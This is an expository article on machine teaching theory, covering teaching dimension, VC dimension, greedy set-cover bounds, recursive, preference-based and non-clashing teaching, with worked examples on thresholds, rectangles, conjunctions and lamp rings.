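# Machine teaching: how a teacher who knows the target chooses training examples, and what follows for teaching a reward function

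## What machine teaching is: a teacher, a learner, a target and a choice of examples

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher should choose training examples for a learner when the teacher already knows what the learner should end up believing. A machine learning algorithm starts from data and looks for a model that fits, whereas a teacher starts from the model, called the *target*, and looks for data that will lead the learner to it, usually as little data as possible. The learner can be a computer program, a robot or a schoolchild, and much of the mathematics applies to all three.

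The field's standard example is a line from 0 to 1 with a threshold on it. Numbers below the threshold are white, and the threshold and all numbers above it are black. A learner sees some numbers with their colours and must estimate the threshold. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) opens with this example to compare three ways of learning, and *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) works through it with an allowed error, ε, of 0.001.

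Suppose first that the numbers arrive at random, spread evenly over the line. This is *passive learning*. The learner can conclude only that the threshold lies between the highest white number and the lowest black one. With n random numbers, neighbours lie about 1/n apart, so the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, or roughly 1,000 for ε = 0.001. This figure is only an order of magnitude, because the chance that 1,000 random numbers all miss the stretch of length 0.001 just above the threshold is about 37%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring that chance down to 5%.

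In *active learning* the learner picks the numbers and someone tells it their colours. The best strategy is to ask each time about the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. If 0.5 turns out black, the threshold is no higher than 0.5, and the next question is about 0.25. After n questions the remaining interval has length 1/2ⁿ, or 1/1024 after ten, so the number of questions needed grows only with log(1/ε).

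Now suppose a teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 chooses the examples. The teacher shows the learner just two, 0.2995 labeled white and 0.3005 labeled black. Every threshold that agrees with both examples lies between them, so whichever one the learner picks is off by at most 0.0005. To reduce the error to a millionth, the teacher still needs only two examples, placed closer together.

| Allowed error | Random examples (order of magnitude) | Questions the learner chooses | Examples the teacher chooses |
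|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

Zhu writes that an active learner still has to explore the boundary, whereas a teacher can guide the learner to it. Both of the teacher's labels are true, and the learner does not need to suspect that anyone chose the examples. The whole gain comes from choosing the examples, and it depends on the teacher being right about the threshold. A teacher who wrongly believed that the threshold was 0.31 would show 0.3095 as white, and the learner would settle near 0.31 just as firmly.

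For other targets, a teacher can save far more examples compared with a learner that asks its own questions. Suppose objects have six yes-or-no features, and the target is a conjunction, a rule that lists the features an object must have, such as "red and round". The teacher can show two objects that are both red and round but differ in the other four features. Because both are positive, the learner can tell that those four features don't matter. A red object that is not round and a round object that is not red, both negative, then show that the rule needs both conditions, for a total of four examples. In general, the teacher needs the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1 examples, where r of the n features matter. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* takes this formula from earlier theory. A learner that has to ask its own questions does worst when all six features matter. Only one of the 64 possible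 objects is then positive, and the learner may hear "no" more than sixty times before it can be sure which one. The teacher needs seven examples: the positive object and six negative ones that each differ from it in a single feature.

### Concepts, version spaces and teaching sets

A smaller line, with only the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, can illustrate the theory's basic terms. A *concept* is a rule that gives every point one of two labels, such as "black from 3 upward". A *concept class* is the set of concepts that could be the target, and the learner knows this set in advance. Here it has five concepts: black from 1, 2, 3 or 4 upward, and no black at all.

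Suppose the learner has seen that 1 is white and 4 is black. Only the concepts with the cut-off at 2, 3 or 4 agree with both examples. These three form the *version space*, the set of concepts in the class that the examples have not ruled out. A *consistent learner* always answers with a member of the version space. Here it could answer 2, 3 or 4, and the definition does not specify which.

A *teaching set* removes that freedom. If the target is "black from 3 upward", the examples "2 is white" and "3 is black" leave it as the only concept in the version space, so every consistent learner must choose it. Some concepts need fewer examples. "Black from 1 upward" needs only one, the point 1 shown as black. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest concept, which is two here.

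On the continuous line, no finite set of true examples can identify the target threshold exactly. However close together the teacher puts the white and the black number, infinitely many thresholds fit between them. The teacher in the opening example therefore only shrinks the version space below the allowed error. Theorists call this approximate teaching, to distinguish it from exact teaching, which leaves only the target.

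The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich a class of concepts is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class *shatters*. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible way of labelling them, it contains a concept that labels them that way. The five cut-off concepts shatter any single point, since some of them make it white and others black. They don't shatter any pair (no cut-off makes 2 black and 3 white, for instance), so their VC dimension is one. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) note that the VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs, and then compare it with their own measure of teaching.

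### Why anyone would teach what they could simply state

Zhu assumes that the teacher can influence the learner only through examples, so a teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 cannot simply tell the learner. The assumption matters because many real learners can be taught only this way.

In the simplest case, the learner is a student. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who wants to teach students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The geologist knows the correct boundaries but can't copy them into the students' minds, so he or she teaches with specimens, some of which teach more than others. In their second example, a spam filter keeps adjusting its threshold in response to incoming mail. An attacker who knows the adjustment rule can't edit the filter's settings, but can send messages designed to move the threshold so that certain spam gets through. Security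 researchers call this training-set poisoning. Formally, the attacker's problem is the same as the geologist's, but with a target that the filter's owner would never have chosen.

A teacher can know the target without being able to write it down. Someone who wants a program to extract certain facts from web pages may recognise every right answer and be able to point to very informative examples, but have no idea what values the program's parameters should take. Zhu and colleagues also count this as machine teaching, because the teacher has full information about how the model ought to behave.

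They also compare teaching to sending a message in code. The target is the message, the teaching set is the encoded text, and the learning algorithm is the decoder. The comparison shows that the teacher has to know the decoder to encode well. In Zhu's 2013 framework, the teacher knows the target, the range of models the learner can represent, and how the learner will respond to any set of data. Zhu calls this a strong assumption and suggests relaxing it by letting the teacher test the learner along the way. The threshold example requires the teacher to know much less, because its two examples work on every consistent learner. How much a teacher must know about the learner varies a good deal between branches of the theory.

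### When the target is a goal

A robot that has to work out what its user wants is also a learner of this kind. Its target is a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action based on how good it is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of feedback for such a robot as a teaching problem.

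A *Markov decision process* is the standard way to describe a setting where someone acts step by step. It lists the possible states, the actions, and the probability of reaching each next state after taking a given action in a given state. For a delivery robot, the states might be positions in a building and the actions moves to a neighbouring position. It also includes a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward on average. In much of this work, the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as steps taken and wet floor crossed, so teaching the reward means teaching the weights.

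Planning derives a policy from a reward function. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner does the reverse. It observes behaviour, assumes that it is good or nearly so, and infers a reward function that would explain it. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, and a person steers it round a puddle, which takes four extra steps. Ignoring discounting, the learner can conclude that the penalty for crossing the puddle is at least 4 points, but not whether it is 5 or 500. The reward functions that still fit form a version space, as the cut-offs did in the earlier example.

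A *preference comparison* is a different sort of evidence, in which the learner presents two courses of action, or trajectories, and a person marks the better one. If the person never errs, the chosen trajectory's total reward is at least as high as the other's. In the usual statistical model, the person can make mistakes but is more likely to choose the better trajectory.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrator simply does the task and doesn't choose demonstrations for what they reveal about the reward function. In 2018, when there were only first results, Zhu and colleagues identified the teacher's problem of finding the best set of demonstrations as a research direction.

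### Where the theory came from

Two pairs of researchers founded the formal theory independently, at almost the same time. In *Teachability in Computational Learning* (1990), a Kyushu University report that became a journal article in 1991, Shinohara and Miyano asked whether a helpful teacher makes more concepts learnable. They found that, if computing time is ignored, the classes learnable from a reasonably small number of selected examples are exactly those learnable from a reasonably small number of random ones. They also proved that some classes can be learned quickly from selected examples but not from random ones, assuming, as most computer scientists believe, that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

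They then set a stricter standard, calling a class "teachable by examples" only if a small sample brings *every* consistent learner to the target. Some classes that are learnable from random examples fail this test, so even a good teacher may need a large sample to teach them to every consistent learner.

Goldman and Kearns presented a first version of their paper in 1991 and published the journal version in 1995. They too required the examples to work on every consistent learner, partly to keep the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code. They also introduced the teaching dimension as the measure of difficulty. Most later theory builds on their paper.

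For two decades the subject stayed mostly within the theory of computation, until Xiaojin Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, brought it closer to working machine learning. Zhu replaced the count of examples with an optimisation problem that weighs the learner's remaining error against the teacher's effort, and showed that the older teaching dimension is a special case. Liu and Zhu (2015) extended the theory in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* because earlier results concerned learners that keep every consistent hypothesis, while modern algorithms pick a single model by optimisation. The 2018 overview brought this work and research in education, robotics and data poisoning under one definition. Work on the older combinatorial questions also continues. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) proves that a refined version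 of the teaching dimension is bounded by the VC dimension, which governs how many random examples a learner needs.

### Another field with the same name

"Machine teaching" has a second meaning that has little to do with smallest teaching sets. In *Machine Teaching* (2017), a position paper from Microsoft Research, Simard, Amershi and colleagues use the term for research that makes people more productive at building models. They focus on tools for labeling documents, defining features, splitting a hard concept into easier ones and tracking versions, so that an expert in cooking or law can build a classifier without a machine learning expert. Some of the same researchers later called this work *Interactive machine teaching*.

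The two fields assume different kinds of teacher. Simard and colleagues hold that people who label examples do not know what program they are using to do it; if they did, they would write it down and would not need machine learning. Their teacher's target can also change. Someone building a classifier for gardening pages may label botanical gardens as gardening, change their mind a week later, and have to relabel all of those pages. In the theory that began with Shinohara, Miyano, Goldman and Kearns, the target is fixed before the first example, and the teacher knows how it labels every point. The person with the web pages fits both descriptions, because they recognise every right answer but cannot write the model.

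## The teaching dimension: the fewest examples that leave one hypothesis standing

On the four-point line, the hardest cut-offs to teach need two examples, so the teaching dimension of that class is two. Goldman and Kearns define the measure for any concept class C by the following formula, where |S| is the number of examples in the teaching set S:

TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of ( min |S| over teaching sets S for c ).

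The inner minimum is the size of the smallest set that works for a given target, chosen by a teacher who knows that target. The outer maximum is this size for the target that needs the most examples. Because the minimum is on the inside, the teacher may use different points for different targets. If the same points had to work for every target, the four-point line would need all four, because neighbouring cut-offs differ in the colour of only one point (cut-offs 2 and 3, for example, differ only at point 2).

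Two upper bounds follow directly for finite classes. Every other hypothesis disagrees with the target on at least one point, so the teacher can rule out each one with a single example, and TD(C) is at most |C| − 1. The teaching dimension also can't exceed the number of questions an active learner needs to identify any target in the class, because the questions and their answers form a teaching set.

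### Rectangles

Suppose each concept is a rectangle on a 20 by 20 grid of points, with sides parallel to the axes. Points inside the rectangle or on its border are positive, and all others are negative. The target has its lower left corner at (5, 8) and its upper right corner at (12, 14). The teacher shows these two corners as positive examples and four points as negative examples, each one step outside a different side: (4, 8), (5, 7), (13, 14) and (12, 15).

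These six examples are enough. Any rectangle that contains both corners contains the whole target, so every rectangle left in the version space is either the target or a larger one. A larger rectangle must extend past at least one side of the target. If it extends past the left side, it contains (4, 8), which is a negative example. The other three negative points rule out rectangles that extend past the other three sides in the same way.

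The teacher also can't drop any of the six examples. With fewer than two positive examples, a rectangle consisting of a single point would fit as well. Four negative examples are necessary because the target can be extended by one row or column on any of its four sides. Each of the four resulting rectangles differs from the target only in the added strip, so the teacher needs a negative example in every strip, and no point lies in two of them. Some rectangles need fewer examples, such as those touching the edge of the grid, but the hardest need six. For boxes in d dimensions, Goldman and Kearns get a teaching dimension of 2 + 2d.

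Six examples are enough to identify any of the grid's 44,100 rectangles. A larger grid has more rectangles, but six examples are still enough.

### Conjunctions

Theorists call a conjunction of yes-or-no features a *monomial*. The formula from the previous section, the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1, also covers rules that require some features to be absent. Goldman and Kearns work through a case with five features, written as a string of ones and zeros, in which the target requires the first feature to be 0 and the second and fifth to be 1.

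| Object | Label | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 01001 | positive | no feature is required to have the opposite value |
| 01111 | positive | features 3 and 4 don't matter |
| 11001 | negative | feature 1 must be 0 |
| 00001 | negative | feature 2 must be 1 |
| 01000 | negative | feature 5 must be 1 |

Each negative object differs from the first positive one in a single feature, so the learner knows which feature made the difference.

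Four examples are not enough to teach this target. With only one positive object, say 01001, the learner could not exclude a stricter rule that also requires feature 3 to be 0, so the teacher needs two positive objects whenever some feature doesn't matter. The teacher also needs three negative objects, one for each of the target's conditions. If there were only two, each would violate at least one condition, and a rule made of one violated condition from each would have at most two conditions. That rule would reject both negative objects and accept everything the target accepts, so it would also fit all the examples. A target with r conditions therefore needs r + 2 examples. If all n features matter, one positive object is enough, and the total is n + 1.

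If each of five features must be 1, must be 0, or doesn't matter, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. The hardest to teach need six examples.

### One faulty part or none

The third class has the largest teaching dimension possible for a class C, |C| − 1, though it looks simpler than either of these. It contains every single-point subset of a set of n points, plus the empty set. For example, a machine might have 100 parts, at most one of them faulty. If part 7 is faulty, the teacher shows part 7 labeled "faulty", and this one example rules out every other hypothesis. If no part is faulty, the teacher can show only working parts, and each rules out just one rival. After 99 examples, the last part could still be faulty, so the teacher needs all 100. In general, the empty set needs n examples, which equals |C| − 1 because the class has n + 1 concepts.

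The class has a VC dimension of one. It shatters any single part, because some concepts label that part faulty and others label it working. It can't shatter a pair, because no concept labels two parts faulty. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (Manurangsi, 2023) uses the same class to illustrate how a single hard concept raises the teaching dimension. It gives the VC dimension as two, but that would require a concept with two faulty parts.

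### Neither dimension bounds the other

The machine example shows that the teaching dimension can be arbitrarily large while the VC dimension stays at one. Part of the reason is that the VC dimension is about learning from random examples, where being approximately right is enough, while the teaching dimension requires the learner to be exactly right. Being approximately right is easy here, because any two concepts disagree about at most two parts. Goldman and Kearns suggest studying a weaker requirement for teaching, under which the teacher only has to rule out concepts that are wrong too often.

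For the opposite case, they construct a class whose VC dimension exceeds its teaching dimension. A small version has eight concepts, numbered 0 to 7, and eleven points. Each of the first eight points belongs to one concept, which labels it positive while the other seven label it negative. On the last three points, each concept's labels spell its number in binary, so concept 5 reads 101. All eight patterns occur on these three points, so the class shatters them, and its VC dimension is three (shattering four points would take sixteen concepts). But a teacher can identify any concept with one example, that concept's own point labeled positive, so the teaching dimension is one. With 1,024 concepts, the same construction gives a VC dimension of ten and a teaching dimension of one.

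No finite class can have a wider gap in this direction, in terms of the ratio, because the VC dimension is at most log₂|C| and the teaching dimension is at least one (leaving aside classes with a single concept). In the other direction, Goldman and Kearns prove that

TD(C) ≤ VCD(C) + |C| − 2^VCD(C).

To see this, suppose the teacher first shows the d points of a largest shattered set. The class contains at least one concept for each of the 2ᵈ labelings, so these examples remove at least 2ᵈ − 1 concepts. At most |C| − 2ᵈ rivals remain, and the teacher can rule out each with one more example. For the machine with 100 parts, the formula gives 1 + 101 − 2 = 100, which is exact.

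The VC dimension is more informative about the easiest concept to teach in a class than about the hardest. Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, cite a 1999 proof by Kuhlmann that every class with VC dimension one contains a concept that can be taught with a single example. For a class with VC dimension d, the best general upper bound they report for the easiest concept is on the order of d² examples. They describe the conjecture that on the order of d examples are enough as still open.

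### Taking one concept away

In the machine example, only the empty set (no faulty parts) is hard to teach. If the learner knows that exactly one part is faulty, the empty set drops out of the class and the teaching dimension falls from 100 to 1. Goldman and Kearns prove that any class with the largest possible teaching dimension, TD(C) = |C| − 1, contains a concept whose removal leaves a class with teaching dimension 1. By contrast, removing a concept lowers the VC dimension by at most 1.

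The proof starts from the hardest concept to teach, f, and a smallest teaching set for it, T. Every example in T must rule out some rival that no other example in T does, since otherwise the teacher could leave it out. If T has |C| − 1 examples, there are as many examples as rivals, so each example rules out exactly one rival. The proof then removes f and makes one of the rivals, g, the new target. Exactly one point in T separates g from f. All the other rivals agree with f about that point and therefore disagree with g, so showing the learner this point with g's label rules them all out.

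In the general version, the teaching dimension is |C| − k, and removing f lowers it to at most k. The teacher again starts with a point in T that separates g from f. Each of the other |C| − k − 1 examples in T has a rival that only it rules out. These rivals all give the first point the same label as f, so the first example eliminates them. Apart from g, that leaves k − 1 rivals, the ones Goldman and Kearns describe T as eliminating "for free". The teacher may need one more example for each, for a total of k.

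The theorem is informative only when the teaching dimension is close to the size of the class, but a single concept can greatly raise the teaching dimension in other classes too. Suppose the class of rectangles also includes an empty one. Each grid point is itself a rectangle, so a teacher can establish that the target is empty only by showing all 400 points. Removing the empty rectangle lowers the teaching dimension to six, but because the class has 44,101 concepts, the theorem guarantees only that removing one lowers it to 43,701 or less. Conjunctions behave in the same way. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) notes that teaching the rule that no object can satisfy ("red and not red") requires every one of the 2ⁿ possible objects as an example.

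| Class | TD without the concept that labels everything negative | TD with it |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty part among 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Rectangles on a 20-by-20 grid | 6 | 400 |
| Conjunctions of five features | 6 | 32 |

Lee, Servedio and Wan, in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, point out that many interesting classes contain the empty set and all single points, and that the teaching dimension of every such class is the number of points. They prefer to average the number of examples needed over all concepts. For the machine with 100 parts, 100 concepts need one example and one needs 100, so the average is 200/101, or just under two. Their main result is that rules made of up to s conjunctions joined by "or" take on the order of n × s examples to teach on average, where n is the number of features, although the worst case takes a number exponential in n. The average isn't always so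 small, and they cite a construction in which it grows with the square root of the number of concepts.

### Finding the smallest teaching set

For rectangles and conjunctions, the teacher can work out which examples to use from the structure of the class. In general, the teacher has to search for them, and this search is a problem called *minimum set cover*. Given a list of items and a collection of sets that each contain some of the items, the task is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain every item.

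Goldman and Kearns translate teaching into a set cover problem. For a fixed target, the items to cover are its rivals, the other |C| − 1 concepts in the class. Each point corresponds to the set of rivals that label it differently from the target. The teacher removes exactly those rivals from the version space by showing the point with its true label. A group of points is therefore a teaching set if and only if its sets cover all the rivals, and the smallest teaching set corresponds to the smallest cover.

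For the target "black from 3 upward" on the four-point line, there are four rivals to cover.

| Example | Rivals it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1 is white | black from 1 |
| 2 is white | black from 1, black from 2 |
| 3 is black | black from 4, no black |
| 4 is black | no black |

No single row covers all four rivals, but the second and third rows together do.

The translation also works in reverse, turning any set cover problem into a teaching problem with a point for each set and a rival for each item. The target labels every point negative, and each rival labels positive only the points whose sets contain its item. A fast method for finding the smallest teaching set in any class would therefore solve any set cover problem quickly. Set cover is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Finding the smallest teaching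 set is therefore NP-hard too, as Shinohara and Miyano independently proved. According to Goldman and Kearns, the problem remains NP-hard even when each point is positive for at most three concepts.

### What greedy search guarantees

A teacher can instead search greedily, always choosing the example that rules out the most remaining rivals. This doesn't always find the smallest set. Suppose there are six rivals and three possible examples: A rules out rivals 1, 2 and 3, B rules out 4, 5 and 6, and C rules out 1, 2, 4 and 5. Greedy search chooses C first and still needs both A and B, which would have been enough without C.

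Young (2008), in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, gives a short proof that greedy search uses at most H(k) times the minimum number of examples. Here k is the largest number of rivals that a single example rules out, and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which is roughly the natural logarithm of k.

The proof divides each example that greedy search picks equally among the remaining rivals it rules out. If an example rules out ten remaining rivals, each gets a share of 1/10, so all the shares add up to the number of examples used. Now take any example from the smallest teaching set. It rules out at most k rivals. When i of these remain, greedy search could remove at least i rivals by choosing this example. Whatever it chooses instead removes at least as many, so the next of these i rivals to be removed gets a share of at most 1/i. The shares of all the rivals this example rules out therefore add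 up to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Adding this up over all the examples in the smallest teaching set gives the bound.

H(k) is about 7.5 for a thousand rivals and 14.4 for a million. For a rectangle on the 20-by-20 grid, which has 44,099 rivals, H(k) is at most 11.3. The smallest teaching set has six examples, so greedy search is sure to find one with at most 67.

No fast method can offer a substantially better guarantee for all classes unless P = NP, which would mean that problems like set cover have fast solutions. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that it is NP-hard to come within (1 − ε) ln n times the minimum, where n is the number of items and ε is any positive number. Melder (2021), in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*, traces such results back to Lund and Yannakakis, who in 1994 ruled out factors below a quarter of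 log n under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

### What the hardness means for a teacher

A greedy teacher may use more examples than necessary, but every consistent learner still ends up with the target. To find the smallest set that works, a teacher can check all sets of one example, then all sets of two, and so on. For a rectangle on the 20-by-20 grid, this means checking up to about 5.5 trillion sets of six points. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) show that no method is essentially faster than this kind of search for a more general version of the problem, under standard assumptions.

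These results concern the worst case over all classes, and the problem can be easy for a particular class. Goldman and Kearns gave efficient methods for several, including boxes and conjunctions, and asked whether the problem is hard for any natural class. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) showed that it is hard for intersections of two half-spaces, which in the plane are the regions on the correct side of two straight lines. For this class, even computing the size of the smallest teaching set is NP-hard. Servedio also showed that some classes of fairly short logical formulas have exponentially large teaching dimensions, so even a teacher with unlimited computing power would need far too many examples.

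Greedy search is practical only when there are few enough rivals to go through, because it has to count how many of them each example removes. With 100 features there are 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many for any teacher to check. The teacher then needs some insight into the class, like the argument about corners and sides for rectangles.

### Learners that make mistakes

All of this assumes that the learner can check without error whether a concept agrees with an example. Telle and colleagues object that neither people nor language models can do this reliably. If a learner discards every concept that seems to disagree with an example, a single mistake can permanently rule out the target.

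They tested this on GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, with five concepts: the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. They first measured how often the model was wrong about whether a given number belongs to each concept. Then they showed it a single number that belongs to only one of the five and asked which one. In the classical theory, any such number is a perfect teaching set. But while numbers with low error rates on the first test led to a wrong answer less than 10% of the time, some of the others did so more than half the time, and a few every time. The researchers chose a weak model with minimal reasoning because stronger ones make almost no mistakes on this task. Still, the result suggests that when several teaching sets are equally small, the teacher should prefer the one the learner can check most easily.

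### What a consistent learner ignores

In the classical model, even a learner that never makes mistakes ignores what the teacher's choice of example implies. If the teacher begins by showing that part 1 of the machine works, a person who trusted the teacher might immediately conclude that no part is faulty, since otherwise the teacher would have shown the faulty one. Zilles and colleagues make this point with the same class, noting that a learner that expected help could settle on the empty set after one negative example. A consistent learner cannot draw this conclusion, because it uses the example only as a fact about part 1 and would learn just as much if the part had been picked at random.

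Teaching a machine without faults therefore takes 100 examples because the learners don't consider why they are seeing a particular example. Goldman and Kearns accepted this to prevent the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code. In their conclusion, they call it an undesirable side effect that some intuitively easy concepts are extremely difficult to teach, and write that they are exploring models with a more powerful teacher that still forbid collusion.

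## Learners that expect a helpful teacher, and the rule against secret codes

A learner that draws conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples can learn from far fewer of them, but the teacher and learner can also cheat by using a secret code. For example, the rectangles on the 20-by-20 grid need up to six examples if the examples have to work for every consistent learner. Suppose the teacher and learner share numbered lists of all 44,100 rectangles and all 79,800 pairs of grid points. To teach rectangle 17, the teacher shows pair 17 with its true labels. The learner ignores the labels, looks up the pair's number and identifies the rectangle after two examples. If a class has no more concepts than points, one example is enough, because point number i can stand for concept number i.

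Theorists call this *collusion*. The examples are all true, but they serve only as a name for the target, not as evidence for it. The same trick works for any class, whatever its structure. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) uses such a code as its example of what a model of teaching should exclude. Zilles and colleagues add a practical objection: a human teacher may not represent concepts the way the machine does, so the two may be unable to agree on a numbering. They also note that the field has no generally accepted definition of a coding trick.

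### A learner that sticks to its answer

Goldman and Kearns excluded codes by requiring the examples to work on every consistent learner. Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, a report that became a journal article in 1996, let the teacher prepare examples for one particular learner, and so needed another safeguard. Their rule has two parts. Every example must be true of the target, and once the teacher's examples have led the learner to the target, further examples that are true of the target must not change the learner's answer. In symbols, if T(c) is the set of examples the teacher uses for concept c, and L(S) is the learner's answer after seeing the examples S, then

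L(S) = c for every S that contains T(c) and agrees with c.

The idea, as *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains it, is that a learner should not give up a guess when new data support it further.

The numbered lists break this rule. Suppose the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), both labeled negative, stand for the rectangle with corners (5, 8) and (12, 14), while (1, 1) and (1, 3), also labeled negative, stand for the rectangle that is one column wider. All three points lie outside both rectangles. A learner that sees all three labeled negative has seen the code for the narrower rectangle plus another example consistent with it, so it must answer with the narrower one. By the same reasoning it must answer with the wider one, and it can't do both.

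But the rule allows a learner to assume that the teacher is helpful. In the machine example, a learner could answer "no part is faulty" until it sees a faulty part. If the machine has no fault, seeing more working parts never changes this learner's answer. If part 7 is faulty and the teacher has shown it, further true examples don't change the answer either.

### Teaching in an agreed order

Zilles and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, *recursive teaching*. In advance, the teacher and the learner find the concepts in the class that need the fewest examples, note a teaching set for each, and remove those concepts from the class. They repeat this with the remaining concepts, whose teaching sets only have to distinguish them from each other, until the class is empty. The *recursive teaching dimension*, or RTD, is the largest number of examples that any concept needs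 at the step when it is removed.

For the machine, the method has two rounds. The first covers "part 7 is faulty" and the other 99 single faults, because one example is enough to teach each of them. Only "no part is faulty" is left for the second round, so it needs no examples. The RTD is the larger of the numbers of examples needed in the two rounds, which is 1. If the teacher shows a working part anyway, the learner still concludes that the machine has no fault.

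For a machine with n parts, recursive teaching therefore reduces the number of examples needed for the hardest concept from n to one. The possible faults are the same and the examples are just as true, so the whole reduction comes from what the learner assumes about its teacher. If that assumption is false, the learner can go wrong. Suppose part 57 is faulty and someone picking parts at random shows that part 3 works. This learner concludes that nothing is wrong, whereas a consistent learner still considers 100 possibilities.

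The teacher and the learner can go through the rectangles from largest to smallest. The teacher then needs only two positive examples, at opposite corners of the rectangle being taught. Any other rectangle that contains both corners is larger and came earlier in the order, so the four negative examples are no longer necessary.

Conjunctions work in a similar way if the rules with the fewest conditions go first. In the earlier case with five features, the two positive objects, 01001 and 01111, are now enough. They agree only on the three features that matter, so any other rule that accepts both has fewer conditions and is no longer a candidate. Two examples are enough however many features there are.

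| Class, including the concept that labels everything negative | TD | RTD | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one faulty part among 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Rectangles on a 20-by-20 grid | 400 | 2 | 4 |
| Conjunctions of five features | 32 | 2 | 5 |

Any order makes a valid plan, but Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression*, note that no order does better than always taking the easiest remaining concept. They also show that the RTD equals the largest k for which the class contains a group of concepts that each need at least k examples to be told apart from the rest of the group. In any order, one member of this group comes first and must be told apart from all the others, which takes at least k examples.

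### Preferences instead of turns

A learner can reach the same results without keeping track of turns if it has a preference among concepts and always chooses the most preferred one in the version space. Gao and colleagues introduced this model, *preference-based teaching*, in 2017. The preferences must not form a cycle. A learner that prefers smaller rectangles needs only the two corners, and one that prefers "no part is faulty" to any fault needs at most one example. For finite classes, the number of examples is the same as in recursive teaching, and the learner prefers concepts that come later in the recursive teaching order.

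The difference lies in infinite classes. On the continuous line, recursive teaching never reaches a threshold such as 0.3, because infinitely many other thresholds fit any finite set of examples the teacher could give for it. But if the learner prefers the highest threshold that agrees with the examples, the teacher only needs to show that 0.3 is black. This rules out every higher threshold, so the learner picks 0.3.

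### Teaching sets that do not clash

Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked how few examples a teacher could use if the Goldman–Mathias rule were the only restriction. One of their examples amounts to four lamps in a ring, with two neighbouring lamps always lit. The four possible concepts are lamps 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1. Whichever lamp the teacher shows, two concepts remain possible, so every concept needs two examples. Agreeing on an order doesn't help, because no concept can be taught first with only one example.

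Now suppose the teacher shows only the first of the two lit lamps, going clockwise. The learner answers "1 and 2" when it sees that lamp 1 is lit, and "4 and 1" when it sees that lamp 4 is lit. These teaching sets are *non-clashing*, which means that for any two concepts, at least one is inconsistent with the other's teaching set. For example, "4 and 1" is consistent with lamp 1 being lit, but "1 and 2" is inconsistent with lamp 4 being lit. The *non-clashing teaching dimension*, or NCTD, is the smallest number of examples per concept with which a teacher can avoid all clashes, which is one in this case.

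No preference order could produce this learner, because its preferences run in a circle. When lamp 1 is lit, it chooses "1 and 2" over "4 and 1". When lamp 2 is lit, it chooses "2 and 3" over "1 and 2", and so on around the ring until it chooses "4 and 1" over "3 and 4". Yet it never changes its guess when it sees more true examples.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the model optimal because non-clashing teaching sets are exactly the ones that the Goldman–Mathias rule permits. The proof is short. Suppose two concepts clash, and show the learner both teaching sets together. These examples are true of both concepts, so under the rule the learner would have to answer with both, as in the case of the two rectangles. A teacher and learner who obey the rule therefore never use clashing sets. For the converse, suppose the sets don't clash, and let the learner look for a concept that agrees with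 everything it has seen and whose teaching set is among the examples. It can never find two, since they would clash, and more true examples don't change which concept it finds. So no model that obeys the rule can need fewer examples than the NCTD, and for every finite class

NCTD ≤ RTD ≤ TD.

"Optimal" here means only optimal under the rule, and the rule allows some teaching that looks very much like a code. Suppose there are two lamps, A and B, and any combination of them can be lit. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give a non-clashing assignment that uses one example for each combination.

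| Lit lamps | Example the teacher shows |
|---|---|
| neither | A is dark |
| only A | B is dark |
| only B | B is lit |
| both | A is lit |

The learner concludes from "A is dark" that B is dark too, although the example is no evidence about B. The rule permits this because further true examples never make the learner change its mind. A teacher can divide m independent lamps into pairs and use half as many examples as lamps (rounded up), whereas recursive teaching needs one example for every lamp. Half is also the minimum. If two combinations differ in a single lamp, at least one of their teaching sets must include that lamp, since otherwise the two would clash, with both sets fitting both combinations. Each combination has m such neighbours, and each neighbouring pair requires at least one such example, so the teaching sets contain at least m/2 examples on average.

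### Comparing RTD with the VC dimension

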